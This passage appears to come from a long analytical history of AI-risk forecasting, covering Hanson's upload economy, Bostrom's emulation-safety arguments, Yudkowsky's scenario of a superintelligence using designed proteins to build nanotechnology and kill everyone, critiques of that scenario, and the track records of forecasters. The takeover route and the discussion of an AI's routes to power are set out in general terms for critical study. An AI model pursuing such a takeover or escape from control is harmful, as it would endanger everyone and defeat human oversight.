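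Hanson expected investors to look for capable people who were content to work hard for very little, and he thought such people would soon dominate the population. Human society, in his view, had been changing too fast for natural selection to keep up, but copying would let selection catch up. He expected uploads to evolve a relaxed attitude to death and to see losing a short-lived copy as not much worse than forgetting a party because of drink.

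Total wealth would grow even as wages fell. A simple textbook model explains why:

output = labour^(2/3) × capital^(1/3).

If the number of machines doubles but the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 26 percent. If factories can make workers as well as machines, doubling both doubles output, and the economy can grow as fast as factories can build more computers and factories. This argument avoids the objection Hanson himself raised against Vinge in 1998, that faster minds would give the economy only a one-time jump.

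For the speed of growth, Hanson looked at history. Bostrom quotes his estimates in *Superintelligence* (2014): the world economy doubled every 224,000 years when people were hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth therefore became about 246 times faster in the first transition and 144 times faster in the second. If a third transition were as large as the second, the economy would double every

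6.3 years ÷ 144 ≈ 16 days.

Two past transitions are very little evidence for a third. The figure also implies that mines, power stations and chip factories could all double their capacity in about two weeks, and the argument about copying minds doesn't show that they could.

Hanson wanted uploading developed quickly. He argued that if governments delayed it, computers would keep getting cheaper, so the first uploads could run faster and make more copies. The change would be more sudden, and a few early uploads would take more of the jobs. He advised ordinary people to own shares and property, because their wages would collapse but their investments could make them rich.

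### Whether emulations would be safer

The Singularity Institute cared more about whether emulations would be safe. Anna Salamon of the institute reported in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that the vast majority of participants at a 2009 workshop thought emulation would be a safer way to reach artificial general intelligence. At the institute's workshop after its 2011 summit, everyone wished that emulations would come first, though this was not a forecast. They worried that the neuroscience needed for emulation would lead to AI based loosely on the brain before anyone could copy a person accurately.

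Salamon suggested that existing knowledge of human psychology could help people choose whom to emulate and design institutions that gave the copies good incentives. Large numbers of fast copies could also watch over later, less humanlike AI systems. But she and her colleague Carl Shulman did not think the world could stop at emulations. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, she presented them as a temporary stage that might help people build safe AI.

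Shulman (2010) also argued, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might help solve global coordination problems, but they could also override human values.

In 1994 Hanson compared the fear of an upload revolt to the fear that short people might rise up one night and kill the tall. He wrote that short people don't do this because they have tall friends and can't be sure who would be killed next. Shulman's argument weakens this comparison considerably, because copies of one person could trust each other far more than short strangers can. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson treated Shulman's paper as additional support for the institute's belief that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world. Shulman thought emulations probably would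 not come before AI.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) examined three reasons to think emulations would be safer than AI. People understand human abilities better than those of an unfamiliar AI, but they don't know how a human mind would respond to being made much smarter. An emulation might inherit human motives, but humans can be cruel, and few have faced the temptation of world domination. The transition might also be slower, though Bostrom saw no clear reason to expect this. Katja Grace, who led a reading group on the book, went further in *Superintelligence 27* (2015), suggesting that emulation might bring unusually abrupt progress.

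Bostrom's larger concern was that the world would face two dangerous transitions instead of one, because AI would eventually outperform emulations. Let *u* be the chance of an existential catastrophe when emulations arrive, and *b* the chance of one when they or their makers later build AI. The total risk is

*u* + (1 − *u*) × *b*.

If *u* is 5 percent and *b* is 10 percent, the total risk of the emulation path is 14.5 percent, which is safer than AI built without emulations if that carries a 20 percent risk. If *u* is 12 percent, with *b* unchanged, the total rises to 20.8 percent and the advantage disappears. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a good way to estimate the real ones.

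Bostrom did think *b* would be lower than the risk of building AI without emulations. If the first team to make emulations had a six-month lead and could run them at 100,000 times human speed, the emulations could spend 50,000 subjective years working out how to control AI. He still found it "very unclear" which path was safer overall, and thought that developing emulations first would appeal only to someone quite pessimistic about humans' ability to manage AI.

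### Technology coupling

Even someone convinced that emulations were safer might have reason not to fund them. Bostrom used the term "technology coupling" for cases where developing one technology strongly tends to bring about another, either because the second must be developed first or because it is an obvious next step. He advised considering what other technologies a project is likely to bring about before pursuing it.

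He worried about neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's organisation without reproducing any particular brain. He thought it would probably be less safe than AI designed from scratch, because engineers could imitate parts of the brain without understanding them. It would also lack an emulation's main safety advantage, which is having human motives by default. A project aiming for a faithful emulation, the best outcome, could therefore produce neuromorphic AI, the worst one.

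*Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, predicted that emulation research would probably lead first to neuromorphic AI, then to a crude emulation with a "distorted human-ish mind", and only later to an accurate copy of a person.

The invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose neuromorphic AI carries a 30 percent risk, while the other risks are 14.5 percent for the emulation path and 20 percent for ordinary AI. If a push for emulation succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise produces neuromorphic AI, it reduces the total risk only if

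14.5 × *p* + 30 × (1 − *p*) < 20,

so *p* has to be above about 65 percent. Believing that emulations are safer isn't enough. The project's supporters also need to be fairly confident that it will get all the way there.

Bostrom acknowledged that the strength of the coupling was debatable, because an emulation requires models of the brain's small parts but no theory of how they produce thought. As evidence for the coupling, he noted that AI researchers had often borrowed ideas from biology and psychology, including artificial neurons and learning from rewards. Eth (2017) made the same comparison of the three routes and connected it to nanotechnology, emphasising the importance of tiny probes for recording from neurons.

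### AI pulled ahead without a brain map

By December 2026 AI systems could write software and prove famous theorems, and nobody had faithfully emulated a worm. Emulations could still come first by Hanson's standard, under which human-level AI has not arrived if a large cut in human labour would still cause a large fall in output, as it would today. But for that to happen, AI progress would probably have to stop for decades.

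Hanson was right that powerful hardware would arrive before anyone could write an intelligent program by hand, but he was wrong to think that the main alternative was copying a brain. Training a neural network also produces software that nobody knows how to write, and it has the advantage he claimed for emulation, which is that engineers don't need a theory of intelligence. They need examples, a training method and many chips, and they understand only part of how the finished network works.

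Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries failed because it assumed that progress would continue at a steady pace. His book appeared four years after the ImageNet competition, when neural networks were already improving quickly. A researcher could accurately report slow progress over the previous twenty years and still have almost no basis for predicting the next ten.

The spillover from brain emulation research that Bostrom feared did not produce today's AI either. Artificial neurons date from the 1940s, long before any emulation project, and machine learning has so far helped brain mapping more than brain mapping has helped machine learning. This is only weak evidence against technology coupling, because no emulation project has advanced far enough to produce the partial knowledge that Bostrom considered dangerous.

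His reason for fearing neuromorphic AI has also turned out to apply to AI developed without detailed study of the brain. Developers do not deeply understand the systems they now build, and those systems don't automatically have human motives, although language models do learn from human writing.

Hanson's account of an emulation economy remains untested. His argument about wages might also apply to AI, because it requires only a worker that is cheap to copy and good enough to replace a person. He said in a footnote that people should prepare for early AI with the same investments. But much of the rest depends on the copies being human. An AI model doesn't take out a loan or decide whether a copy's life would be worth living, and its owner chooses how many copies to run. A world full of AI workers would therefore provide little evidence about whether emulations would form Shulman's superorganisms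 or evolve the values Hanson expected.

### Could emulation research still make AI safer?

Some researchers still hope that emulation can help with AI safety. Wiley's *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (2019) summarised a workshop on the subject that included interviews with Sandberg, Goertzel and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who helped set up two existential-risk organisations. Foresight Institute's *Advancing safe AI neurotech BCI and WBE for AI alignment* argues that emulation could make alignment possible by advancing the understanding of human nature. Supporters have also proposed copying trustworthy people to supervise AI, or gradually enhancing an emulation until it becomes a superintelligence with human values.

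Cost is a serious obstacle to using emulations as supervisors. Hanson assumed in 1994 that a brain would need 10¹⁵ instructions a second and 10¹⁵ bits of memory, or 125 terabytes. The estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues is 10,000 times higher for speed and 8 to 24 times higher for memory. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so storing their 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes takes

12,500 to 37,500 chips.

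If each chip rents for about $2 an hour, one emulation would cost $25,000 to $75,000 an hour. A human supervisor or an AI is much cheaper. Supporters of emulation were discussing this problem by 2023, and the Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* lists a talk on "The Economic Parity Challenge".

An emulation on such hardware also would not think much faster than a person. At the speed-up of 100,000 that Bostrom used to fit 50,000 years of safety research into six months, the roadmap's electrical model would have to finish each update in a billionth of a second. A message between machines in a data centre takes roughly a thousand times longer, so his speed-up would need a very different kind of computer.

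A copy of a trustworthy person might not be trustworthy. Drugs and lack of sleep can noticeably change someone's judgement by altering brain chemistry. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for how synapses change could be similarly impaired, and its makers might not notice until it had been running for weeks. Most current brain models leave out long-term learning.

Using an emulation to study human values avoids some of these problems, because a few slow copies might be enough. But researchers can already interview living people and run experiments with them, and language models contain a lot of information about what people value. An emulation seems unlikely to add anything soon enough to affect how companies build their first superintelligent systems.

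A better case for emulation imagines that governments stop the development of more powerful AI, and that emulations become available before the agreement collapses. Even with advanced AI helping, this would take time, because neurons grown for experiments need months to mature and scientists would want to test the method on mice before killing a person to scan a brain. Suppose the work takes *T* months, research done today would shorten it by *d* months, and the agreement has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month. The chance that the head start makes the difference is about

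*h* × *d* × e^(−*hT*), which is never more than *d* ÷ (2.718 × *T*).

If the work takes a year and today's research saves a month, that is at most 3 percent, and only if there is an agreement. Someone who expects AI to kill nearly everyone might still consider this worthwhile. But today's research would probably save less than a month, since the AI available by then could quickly redo much of it.

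Opponents who think emulation research is harmful revive Bostrom's coupling argument, that work on emulation would also advance AI. On the way to a complete emulation, scientists would learn how parts of the brain remember, plan and learn, and AI companies have the money and staff to use those discoveries first. Emulation researchers might also fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning, which would make the result more capable without making it more human. A project large enough to copy a human brain would be hard to keep secret. Some investors already want the partial knowledge for its own sake. Flourish, a company with reported funding of $500 million, hopes to find the brain's core algorithm.

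Supporters can answer that neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI, and that a wiring map does not show how a brain learns. Both points are fair, but they support mapping more than emulation, because a useful emulation would have to learn. The risk of speeding up AI also depends on the budget. Spending a few million dollars on mapping fly brains will probably neither protect the world from AI nor speed AI up much, whereas a crash programme to copy a human mind would have to uncover learning rules that AI companies might want.

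## Nanotechnology as a tool of superintelligent AI

In his plan of 2000, Yudkowsky wanted to build an AI in time to protect people from nanotechnology. Eight years later he described nanotechnology as something a hostile AI could build for itself. AI still comes first in this version, but it is now the danger, and it uses molecular machines to act on the world. This idea has lasted much longer than the fear that armies would get assemblers first, probably because it doesn't depend on a date. Something much smarter than human engineers could develop assemblers in a week, even if the engineers would need a century.

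### From proteins to machines in a week

Yudkowsky set out the scenario in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. It begins with an AI that thinks far faster than people but has no machinery of its own. In general terms, the AI then takes three steps:

1. It learns to predict how proteins fold, well enough to design proteins that do particular jobs.
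2. It has commercial laboratories make those molecules to order.
3. The molecules form a crude machine that can follow instructions, and the AI uses this machine to build better ones until it has full molecular nanotechnology.

This is close to the protein route that Drexler proposed in 1986, except that the AI does in days what Drexler expected engineers to do over decades. Yudkowsky imagined that it might take about a week from the moment the AI could solve the folding problem. For an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, a week is about 19,200 years of thinking time. (Yudkowsky's own figure was 19,500.)

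The uploads in Bostrom's 1998 message start with assemblers, so they have a fast laboratory from the beginning, whereas Yudkowsky's AI has to use ordinary laboratories to get one. Yudkowsky used the term "rapid infrastructure" for what the AI lacked, a way to change the physical world about as fast as it could think. Molecular nanotechnology suited this because its basic operations are quick and because atoms are ready-made, identical parts from which machines could copy themselves. Contrary Research, an investor's research site, quotes an estimate by J. Storrs Hall and Robert Freitas that mature nanotechnology could duplicate every building, road and vehicle in the United States in a week.

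Yudkowsky didn't offer the three steps as a forecast of what an AI would do. He wrote that he might find a better way himself if he had thousands of years to think, and that a smarter mind certainly could. He compared the AI to someone who breaks into a computer by combining several minor weaknesses and tries another path whenever one is blocked. He also thought designers should assume that an AI would have absolute power, because a design that would hurt people under that assumption is a bad design anyway. This is a sensible design rule, but it isn't evidence about how powerful any AI will be.

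### Hanson's doubts and the later versions

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky said he meant an AI quickly making advances that would take people decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology built from made-to-order proteins.

In the post "Whither Manufacturing?", Hanson complained that people who talked about "full-scale nanotechnology" seemed to picture a fridge-sized home appliance that could make anything cheaply. He saw no general law that production becomes more local. Big specialised factories often win because they make one product in bulk at low cost, and molecular factories might face the same trade-off. This is a good objection to the idea that an AI would get rich by selling what its machines made, but it is weaker if the AI wants independence or a weapon,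 because it could then accept high costs.

Hanson's broader objection was that progress usually comes from many small innovations spread across many organisations, so one project is seldom far ahead in everything. The three steps require an AI to lead in protein chemistry, machine design and manufacturing at once. The two men disagreed mainly about whether general intelligence would supply all three together, as Yudkowsky thought.

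The best-known version of the scenario is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists reasons he expects artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. In this version, the first molecular factory builds "diamondoid bacteria", tiny robots made of diamond-like material. They copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world and kill everybody at the same moment. Yudkowsky called this a "lower-bound model", meaning that a real superintelligence would do at least this well.

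In the same list, nanotechnology also plays a part in saving humanity. Yudkowsky argued that the first people to control a powerful AI would have to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example was using nanomachines to destroy all the world's graphics chips, which he chose as a slight overestimate of how much power the task would take, not as a recommendation.

By 2025 molecular machines were less central to the argument. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a fictional AI that gains power through money, human helpers and an engineered disease, and turns to molecular machinery only late in the story. The change makes their case easier to believe, because the story's early stages no longer rely on a technology that may not work.

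### AlphaFold and the folding problem

In 2008 critics mostly attacked the first step. What a protein does depends largely on the shape its chain of amino acids folds into. If each link in a chain of 100 could take just three positions, the chain would have

3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁷

possible shapes, far too many to try one by one. Yudkowsky recalls in *AGI Ruin* that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve the problem without planet-sized supercomputers. The obvious reply was that real proteins fold in seconds or less, so they can't be trying every shape either.

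Every two years, teams in the CASP contest predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2018, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind entered a neural network called AlphaFold, which beat every other team, though its predictions were still much less accurate than laboratory measurements. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 did so well on most types of protein that the organisers declared the prediction problem essentially solved, according to Fortune (2021). Venki Ramakrishnan, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the structure of the ribosome, called it "a stunning advance" in Fortune (2020). DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 2 in a few weeks on hardware equivalent to one or two hundred graphics chips.

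The critics who thought protein folding would require planet-sized computers were therefore wrong, and Yudkowsky was right to point this out. But he had expected a superintelligence to solve the problem, and a program that could do nothing else solved it first.

AlphaFold 2 is less helpful to him when we look at how it works. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over half a century. To predict a new structure, it also compares the protein with its relatives in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded shape. AlphaFold replaced future experiments by learning from past ones, not by working out folding from the laws of physics. Nobody has a similar collection of measurements for molecular machines unlike anything in nature.

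Six years have passed since then, and no one has built an assembler. Yudkowsky's one-week timeline starts only once a superintelligence exists, so the delay doesn't refute it. But the delay shows that predicting structures was only one of several hard problems, and that solving it does not bring the others close to a solution.

### Protein design by a general-purpose model

The scenario also requires an AI to solve the reverse problem of finding a protein that does a given job. Specialised programs have been able to do some of this for years. In November 2026 a general-purpose model did part of it too, which is closer to what Yudkowsky described, since his AI was not a dedicated biology program.

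OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports laboratory evidence that the models' designs bound to five different targets. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and used reasoning and ordinary programming tools to design small proteins that would bind to them. In one case it first proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would support the fit. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The protein company Onava then made 322 of them, of which 35 (10.9 percent) bound to their targets.

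The average covers large differences between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports 18 successes for the easiest target and one for the hardest. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a success rate of 19 percent, but the experiments differed, so the comparison is rough.

The models did much better when they started from a working protein. In a second round, they redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new sequences bound. With fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, 179 of 272 redesigned versions still bound. About two thirds of the modified proteins therefore worked, compared with one ninth of the new ones. This counts against the third step of Yudkowsky's scenario, because a machine that builds other machines out of proteins would have to be designed without a working example.

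OpenAI's strongest internal model also beat RFdiffusion, by 43.7 percent to 27.8 percent, on a computer test of designing a protein around a fixed piece of structure. Tests like this deserve less weight than the laboratory results. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, which describes an earlier protein model, calls computer-only evaluations "often of limited value" because it was unclear whether better scores led to anything more useful in reality.

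OpenAI acknowledged that it had not shown an AI designing proteins from start to finish, and that its models were still weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence. Binding is also the simplest job a designed protein can have. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, points out that a protein that binds is a long way from being a working drug. Such a protein is much further from working as part of an assembler.

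### How far thinking can replace experiments

Suppose a machine needs *k* newly designed parts, and each design has a chance *s* of working the first time. An AI that builds the whole machine without testing any of the parts succeeds with probability *s*ᵏ. At OpenAI's success rate, a machine with five parts has a chance of

0.109⁵ ≈ 0.000015, or about one in 65,000.

The AI would be much more likely to succeed if it could test designs for each part separately. Testing 26 designs for a part would give it a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works, so about 130 tests would probably be enough to find a working design for each of the five parts. Without testing, it would need a success rate of 99.3 percent per part to have even odds of designing a working machine with 100 parts. The main dispute about the scenario is whether a superintelligence could get anywhere near that rate by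 reasoning alone.

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal made one of the most detailed cases against this scenario in 2023. titotal found no scientific literature on diamondoid bacteria, and the phrase appeared to be Yudkowsky's own. The closest real research tried to build diamond-like structures with microscope probes, and it had produced many calculations but few experiments. titotal doubted that any AI could develop working nanomachines from that research without a great deal of laboratory work.

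In 2026, Canadian researchers placed carbon on silicon, which nobody had managed when titotal was writing. But their work also illustrates titotal's point, because even specialists with good simulation software had to redesign one of their tools after testing it.

titotal also explained why simulation is so difficult, using the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have. A unit of table salt has 28 electrons. Describing them exactly, with space divided into only ten points in each direction, takes

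10³ ˣ ²⁸ = 10⁸⁴ numbers,

which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations. The cost of a common rough method grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and the cost of a better one grows with the fourth power. titotal estimated what this would mean on a 128-core computer:

| Electrons | Rough method | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
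| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The rough method often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two. The better method is still off by about 8 percent for diamond, which has a very simple structure.

Band gaps are harder to predict than some properties that matter for molecular machines, such as whether a stiff part will keep its shape. Engineers can also choose designs that are easy to simulate, as Drexler suggested for proteins in 1986. Drexler's *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* goes further and states that existing molecular-dynamics programs can easily model the machinery. These programs calculate how atoms move under approximate forces. They handle bearings and gears well, but the usual versions don't model bonds forming and breaking, so they can't simulate an assembler's basic function of making bonds.

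Defenders answer that a superintelligence would find better approximations, and it probably would, since people keep finding them. titotal replied that mathematics limits how accurate a calculation can be in a given time, and that nobody can assume the limit allows enough accuracy. Neither side knows where the limit is for this problem. A quantum computer might allow more accuracy in the same time, because simulating electrons is one of the few tasks that clearly suit such machines, but the AI would need access to one much larger than any that exists.

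Yudkowsky's deeper argument in *AGI Ruin* is that a smarter mind needs less evidence. Each bit of information can at most rule out half of the possibilities, weighted by how likely they are, and people come nowhere near that limit. The OpenAI tests show how much room there is. A yes-or-no result that comes out positive 11 percent of the time carries about half a bit, so 322 results carry about 160 bits, in principle enough to pick out one possibility from

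2¹⁶⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁸.

Yudkowsky is right that the theoretical limit on how efficiently an AI can learn is very high. But to learn that efficiently, an AI would have to calculate what result every test would give under each possibility, and this is the calculation that titotal thinks would take too much computing power.

His example of fast learning is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. But AlphaZero had a lot of evidence to learn from. It played millions of games, which it could do in a day because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. The mathematical proofs of 2026 had a similar advantage because software can check every step. A simulated protein only approximates a real one, so an AI that practised on simulations alone would also learn their mistakes.

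Yudkowsky accepts part of this, writing in the same list that it would be too expensive to run a million failed attempts at nanotechnology, so an AI that succeeded would have to apply what it had learned elsewhere to a very different problem. He and titotal agree that trial and error in the laboratory is expensive, but disagree about how much of it intelligence can make unnecessary.

His timetable requires it to save nearly all of it. The company behind the carbon experiments took about 18 years to reach them. If a fraction *x* of that work has to happen at laboratory speed, however clever the researcher, then a superintelligence would need at least 18 × *x* years to repeat it. To finish in a week, *x* would have to be about

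7 days ÷ 6,575 days ≈ 0.1 percent.

If *x* is 10 percent, the same work would take nearly two years and still end with a few dozen atoms on a piece of silicon. Some of the 18 years surely went to raising money, hiring people and waiting for equipment, and a well-supplied AI could avoid those delays. Even so, 10 percent seems a more natural guess than 0.1 percent.

Two years would still be very fast. An AI also wouldn't have to work in secret. People already build and test proteins that AI models design, and an AI that was good at this would easily get more laboratory time. The need for experiments is therefore a strong argument against the one-week version, but a much weaker one against AI eventually developing nanotechnology. It would mainly give people more time to notice what was happening.

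Drexler now takes roughly this view. He writes that AI protein design has unblocked the path he proposed in 1981, after forty years of disappointing progress, but that the chain of developments from there "remains long". He expects it to run through several more generations of materials and devices, with design as the bottleneck and AI determining how fast it is overcome. Drexler has more invested in the idea than anyone, and his account is optimistic, but it doesn't describe anything that could happen in a week.

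### "Only an example"

Many of Yudkowsky's defenders think the argument about chemistry misses the point. In *AGI Ruin*, he presents nanotechnology as his usual concrete example, but his claim is that a sufficiently powerful mind would find some way to overpower humanity. Similarly, an amateur playing chess against a strong program can safely predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a shorter statement of the case, starts from the claim that an AI capable of science and engineering would vastly outperform people almost at once.

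The defence is a reasonable one. If an AI has *n* independent routes to power, and each has a chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If ten independent routes each have a 20 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 89 percent. Ruling out one route lowers that only to 87 percent, so proving that diamondoid bacteria can't exist would barely weaken the conclusion.

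But the routes may not be independent. If all ten also require the AI to run many experiments without anyone stopping it, and it has a 30 percent chance of managing this, the total falls to about 27 percent, and adding more routes cannot raise it above 30 percent. So titotal's argument about experiments matters more than the one about diamond. Chess is also a convenient comparison for the defenders, because both players see the whole board and the program can calculate exactly what each move does.

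Nanotechnology is also harder to replace in the scenario than other examples, because it both kills people and then provides the factories and power that the AI needs to carry on without them. *One does not simply replace the humans* challenges the idea that an AI could easily become independent of human infrastructure. There may be other ways to kill people, but an AI that killed everyone before it could maintain power stations and make its own chips would soon stop running.

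Enough ordinary robots could do the second job. Drexler thinks advances in robotics, production and automated research will have broadly similar effects to nanotechnology, and concludes that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary". He means this as a hopeful remark about what AI could do for people, but it also supports Yudkowsky's defenders, because an AI that could take over through an economy full of robots wouldn't need an assembler. But that route would take years instead of a week, and people would be building and supplying most of the robots.

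The defence that a specific step was only an example becomes a problem when people use it to protect the conclusion from all evidence. Yudkowsky fairly cites AlphaFold as a success for his way of thinking, because it refuted a specific objection. But if people use this defence to dismiss the failure of a specific step, evidence can only strengthen the argument. Nobody can test the claim that a sufficiently powerful mind would find a way, because one can always say that a mind that failed wasn't powerful enough.

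A defender can make the scenario more testable by predicting what should happen before it occurs. If intelligence can largely replace experiments, better models should need fewer and fewer laboratory tests per success, and should start to design complicated molecular devices that work on the first attempt. If the number of tests per success hardly falls as models improve, that should count against the fast versions of the scenario, including those that don't mention nanotechnology.

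### Which links have held up

Events have confirmed the early links, at least in part, and left the later ones untested:

| Link in the scenario | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A computer can predict how proteins fold | Largely confirmed in 2020, without superintelligence |
| A general-purpose AI can design proteins for a chosen job | Confirmed for binding only, with help from specialised models |
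| Laboratories will make the molecules to order | Confirmed, and already routine in 2008 |
| Designed proteins can form a programmable machine that builds other machines | Nobody has done it |
| Such a machine can lead to self-copying machines of diamond-like material | Not tested, and experts disagree about whether it is possible |
| A superintelligence could do all this in about a week | Not tested, because no superintelligence exists |

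None of the six has been refuted. The old objection that protein folding would need planet-sized computers has most clearly failed, but the opposite view, that folding was the last serious obstacle, has also aged badly. Contrary Research still puts general atomic-level manufacturing at least decades away, although it expects AI-designed proteins to be very useful to industry much sooner.

The fourth link is the most useful to track because researchers can test it without a superintelligence. They could use the AI models of 2026 to try to build a simple programmable machine out of proteins, and success would make the rest of the scenario considerably more plausible. For now, about nine in ten of GPT-6.2's new designs fail at the much easier task of binding to a target.

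## How accurate the forecasters were, and how far to trust them

Few readers can check an argument about protein chemistry or brain scanning themselves, so many judge the people making it by reputation, which makes those people's track records worth checking. Several people have scored these forecasters' old predictions. The scores are mostly low, but they are harder to interpret than they look.

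### Dates for human-level AI

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute searched the literature from the 1950s onwards and collected 257 predictions about AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 about when a machine would have roughly human mental abilities, and assigned each a single date. Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute and Sotala at Yudkowsky's, so neither had an obvious motive to make such forecasts look bad.

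They tested two old jokes about the field. The data supported the joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, which was the most common forecast among both experts and non-experts, but not the joke that people always predict AI will arrive shortly before their own deaths.

If forecasters were following real progress, the wait should have got shorter over the decades. In October 1997 Yudkowsky thought he could see this happening. He told the Extropians list that the expected date of the singularity had moved from 2035 to 2020 between 1980 and 1995. On those figures the wait had shrunk from 55 years to 25, so it was losing two years for every year that passed and would reach zero after another

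25 ÷ 2 = 12.5 years,

in about 2008. He admitted that this was his "oddest calculating method yet". Hal Finney, another subscriber, had found that the singularity always stayed 20 to 30 years away, and wanted evidence for the 1980 figure. Armstrong and Sotala's data suggest that Finney was right.

Published dates for the arrival of AI come mainly from people who expect it fairly soon, because someone who thinks it is two centuries away has little reason to write about when it will arrive. The clustering of these dates therefore doesn't prove that everyone was guessing.

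Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predicted dates for AI were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Katja Grace later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed with her. Their other reason to doubt experts doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. People learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicted in 1995 that AI would arrive in 2020 had to wait 25 years for a single result.

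### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil is easier to score because he published long lists of predictions with dates. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019 in some detail. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong had nine volunteers rate 172 of the predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group rated them through Youtopia, a website for volunteers.

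The nine volunteers marked 42 percent of the predictions true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false, and could not decide about the rest. The Youtopia group marked 30 percent true and 57 percent false. Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 predictions as right (94 percent), and 127 of 147 (86 percent) on a longer list. On a strict reading, only about 7 percent of his predictions in a list on Wikipedia were right.

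His predictions for 2019 did considerably worse. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that volunteers judged more than half of them strongly wrong.

Many of Kurzweil's misses came from expecting growth to speed up in almost every field. In 2001, for example, he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. The actual increase was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, so he had also rounded up the starting number.

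### Seven forecasts from 1995

The second half of Tabarrok's *A Double Feature on the Extropians* reviews the dates seven Extropians predicted in 1995 for things like indefinite lifespans and self-copying machines that eat asteroids. The dates almost certainly come from "Future Forecasts", an article in issue 15 of the movement's magazine. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index to the magazine, lists the article's contributors as Gregory Benford, Stephen Bridge, Drexler, the futurist FM-2030, Mark Miller, Max More and Nick Szabo.

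Drexler was reportedly the least accurate forecaster. He is said to have expected that by 2026 there would be complete assemblers, uploaded minds, the revival of people frozen after death, and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. None of this has happened. The last prediction looks unachievable, since the nearest star is more than four light years away and the forecast allowed only 31 years to get there and build an economy.

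Drexler's admirers can reply that he was off by only a factor of two if most of these things exist by 2056. A historian might then call the forecast impressive, but it would still have been useless to anyone planning for 2026. Drexler also got some forecasts right. In 1986 he expected a worldwide hypertext system within about a decade, and the World Wide Web appeared in that time.

Drexler knew the most about assemblers but did worst, which may be fairly typical. According to *Futurism's Track Record*, futurists have been much better than the educated opinion of their time at judging what is technically possible, but they often expect it too soon and have shown little ability to predict which inventions will make commercial sense. These are one reader's impressions of the history, not measurements, but they fit Drexler well. Protein design became ordinary engineering, but the profits that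 were supposed to drive further progress towards assemblers never appeared.

### What a percentage can hide

Some predictions are too vague to grade. In a discussion of Kurzweil called *disappointment in the future*, a reader wondered whether a "growing" Luddite movement could mean one that went from 5,000 people to 10,000. The answer depends on how generous the grader is, which probably explains part of the gap between Kurzweil's score of 94 percent and the volunteers' 42 percent.

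The score also depends on how a passage is divided into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers who graded predictions for *Assessing Kurzweil* marked the first half false and the second half true, which gave Kurzweil one out of two for a passage whose only bold claim was wrong. Adding enough obvious predictions can raise a forecaster's score to almost any level.

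*Assessing Kurzweil* concludes that even 30 percent accuracy is much better than chance, because most of the predictions were specific. That is probably true but not very informative, because nobody knows what an ordinary well-read person would have scored in 1999, and it is hard to judge now which predictions were obvious then.

Graders can reduce the problem of hand-picked examples by collecting everything a forecaster wrote. Researchers have tried this with Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, searching 475 texts that cover about a third of their nonfiction. The overall results were more favourable to futurists than Kurzweil's were. But most of the predictions had no clear date, so the researchers had to assign a typical one before grading them.

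Even a complete collection of forecasts leaves out what the forecasters never thought of, and none of the scores above includes a penalty for these omissions. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* considered missing antibiotics or home computers altogether a worse failure than predicting something that arrives late.

### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

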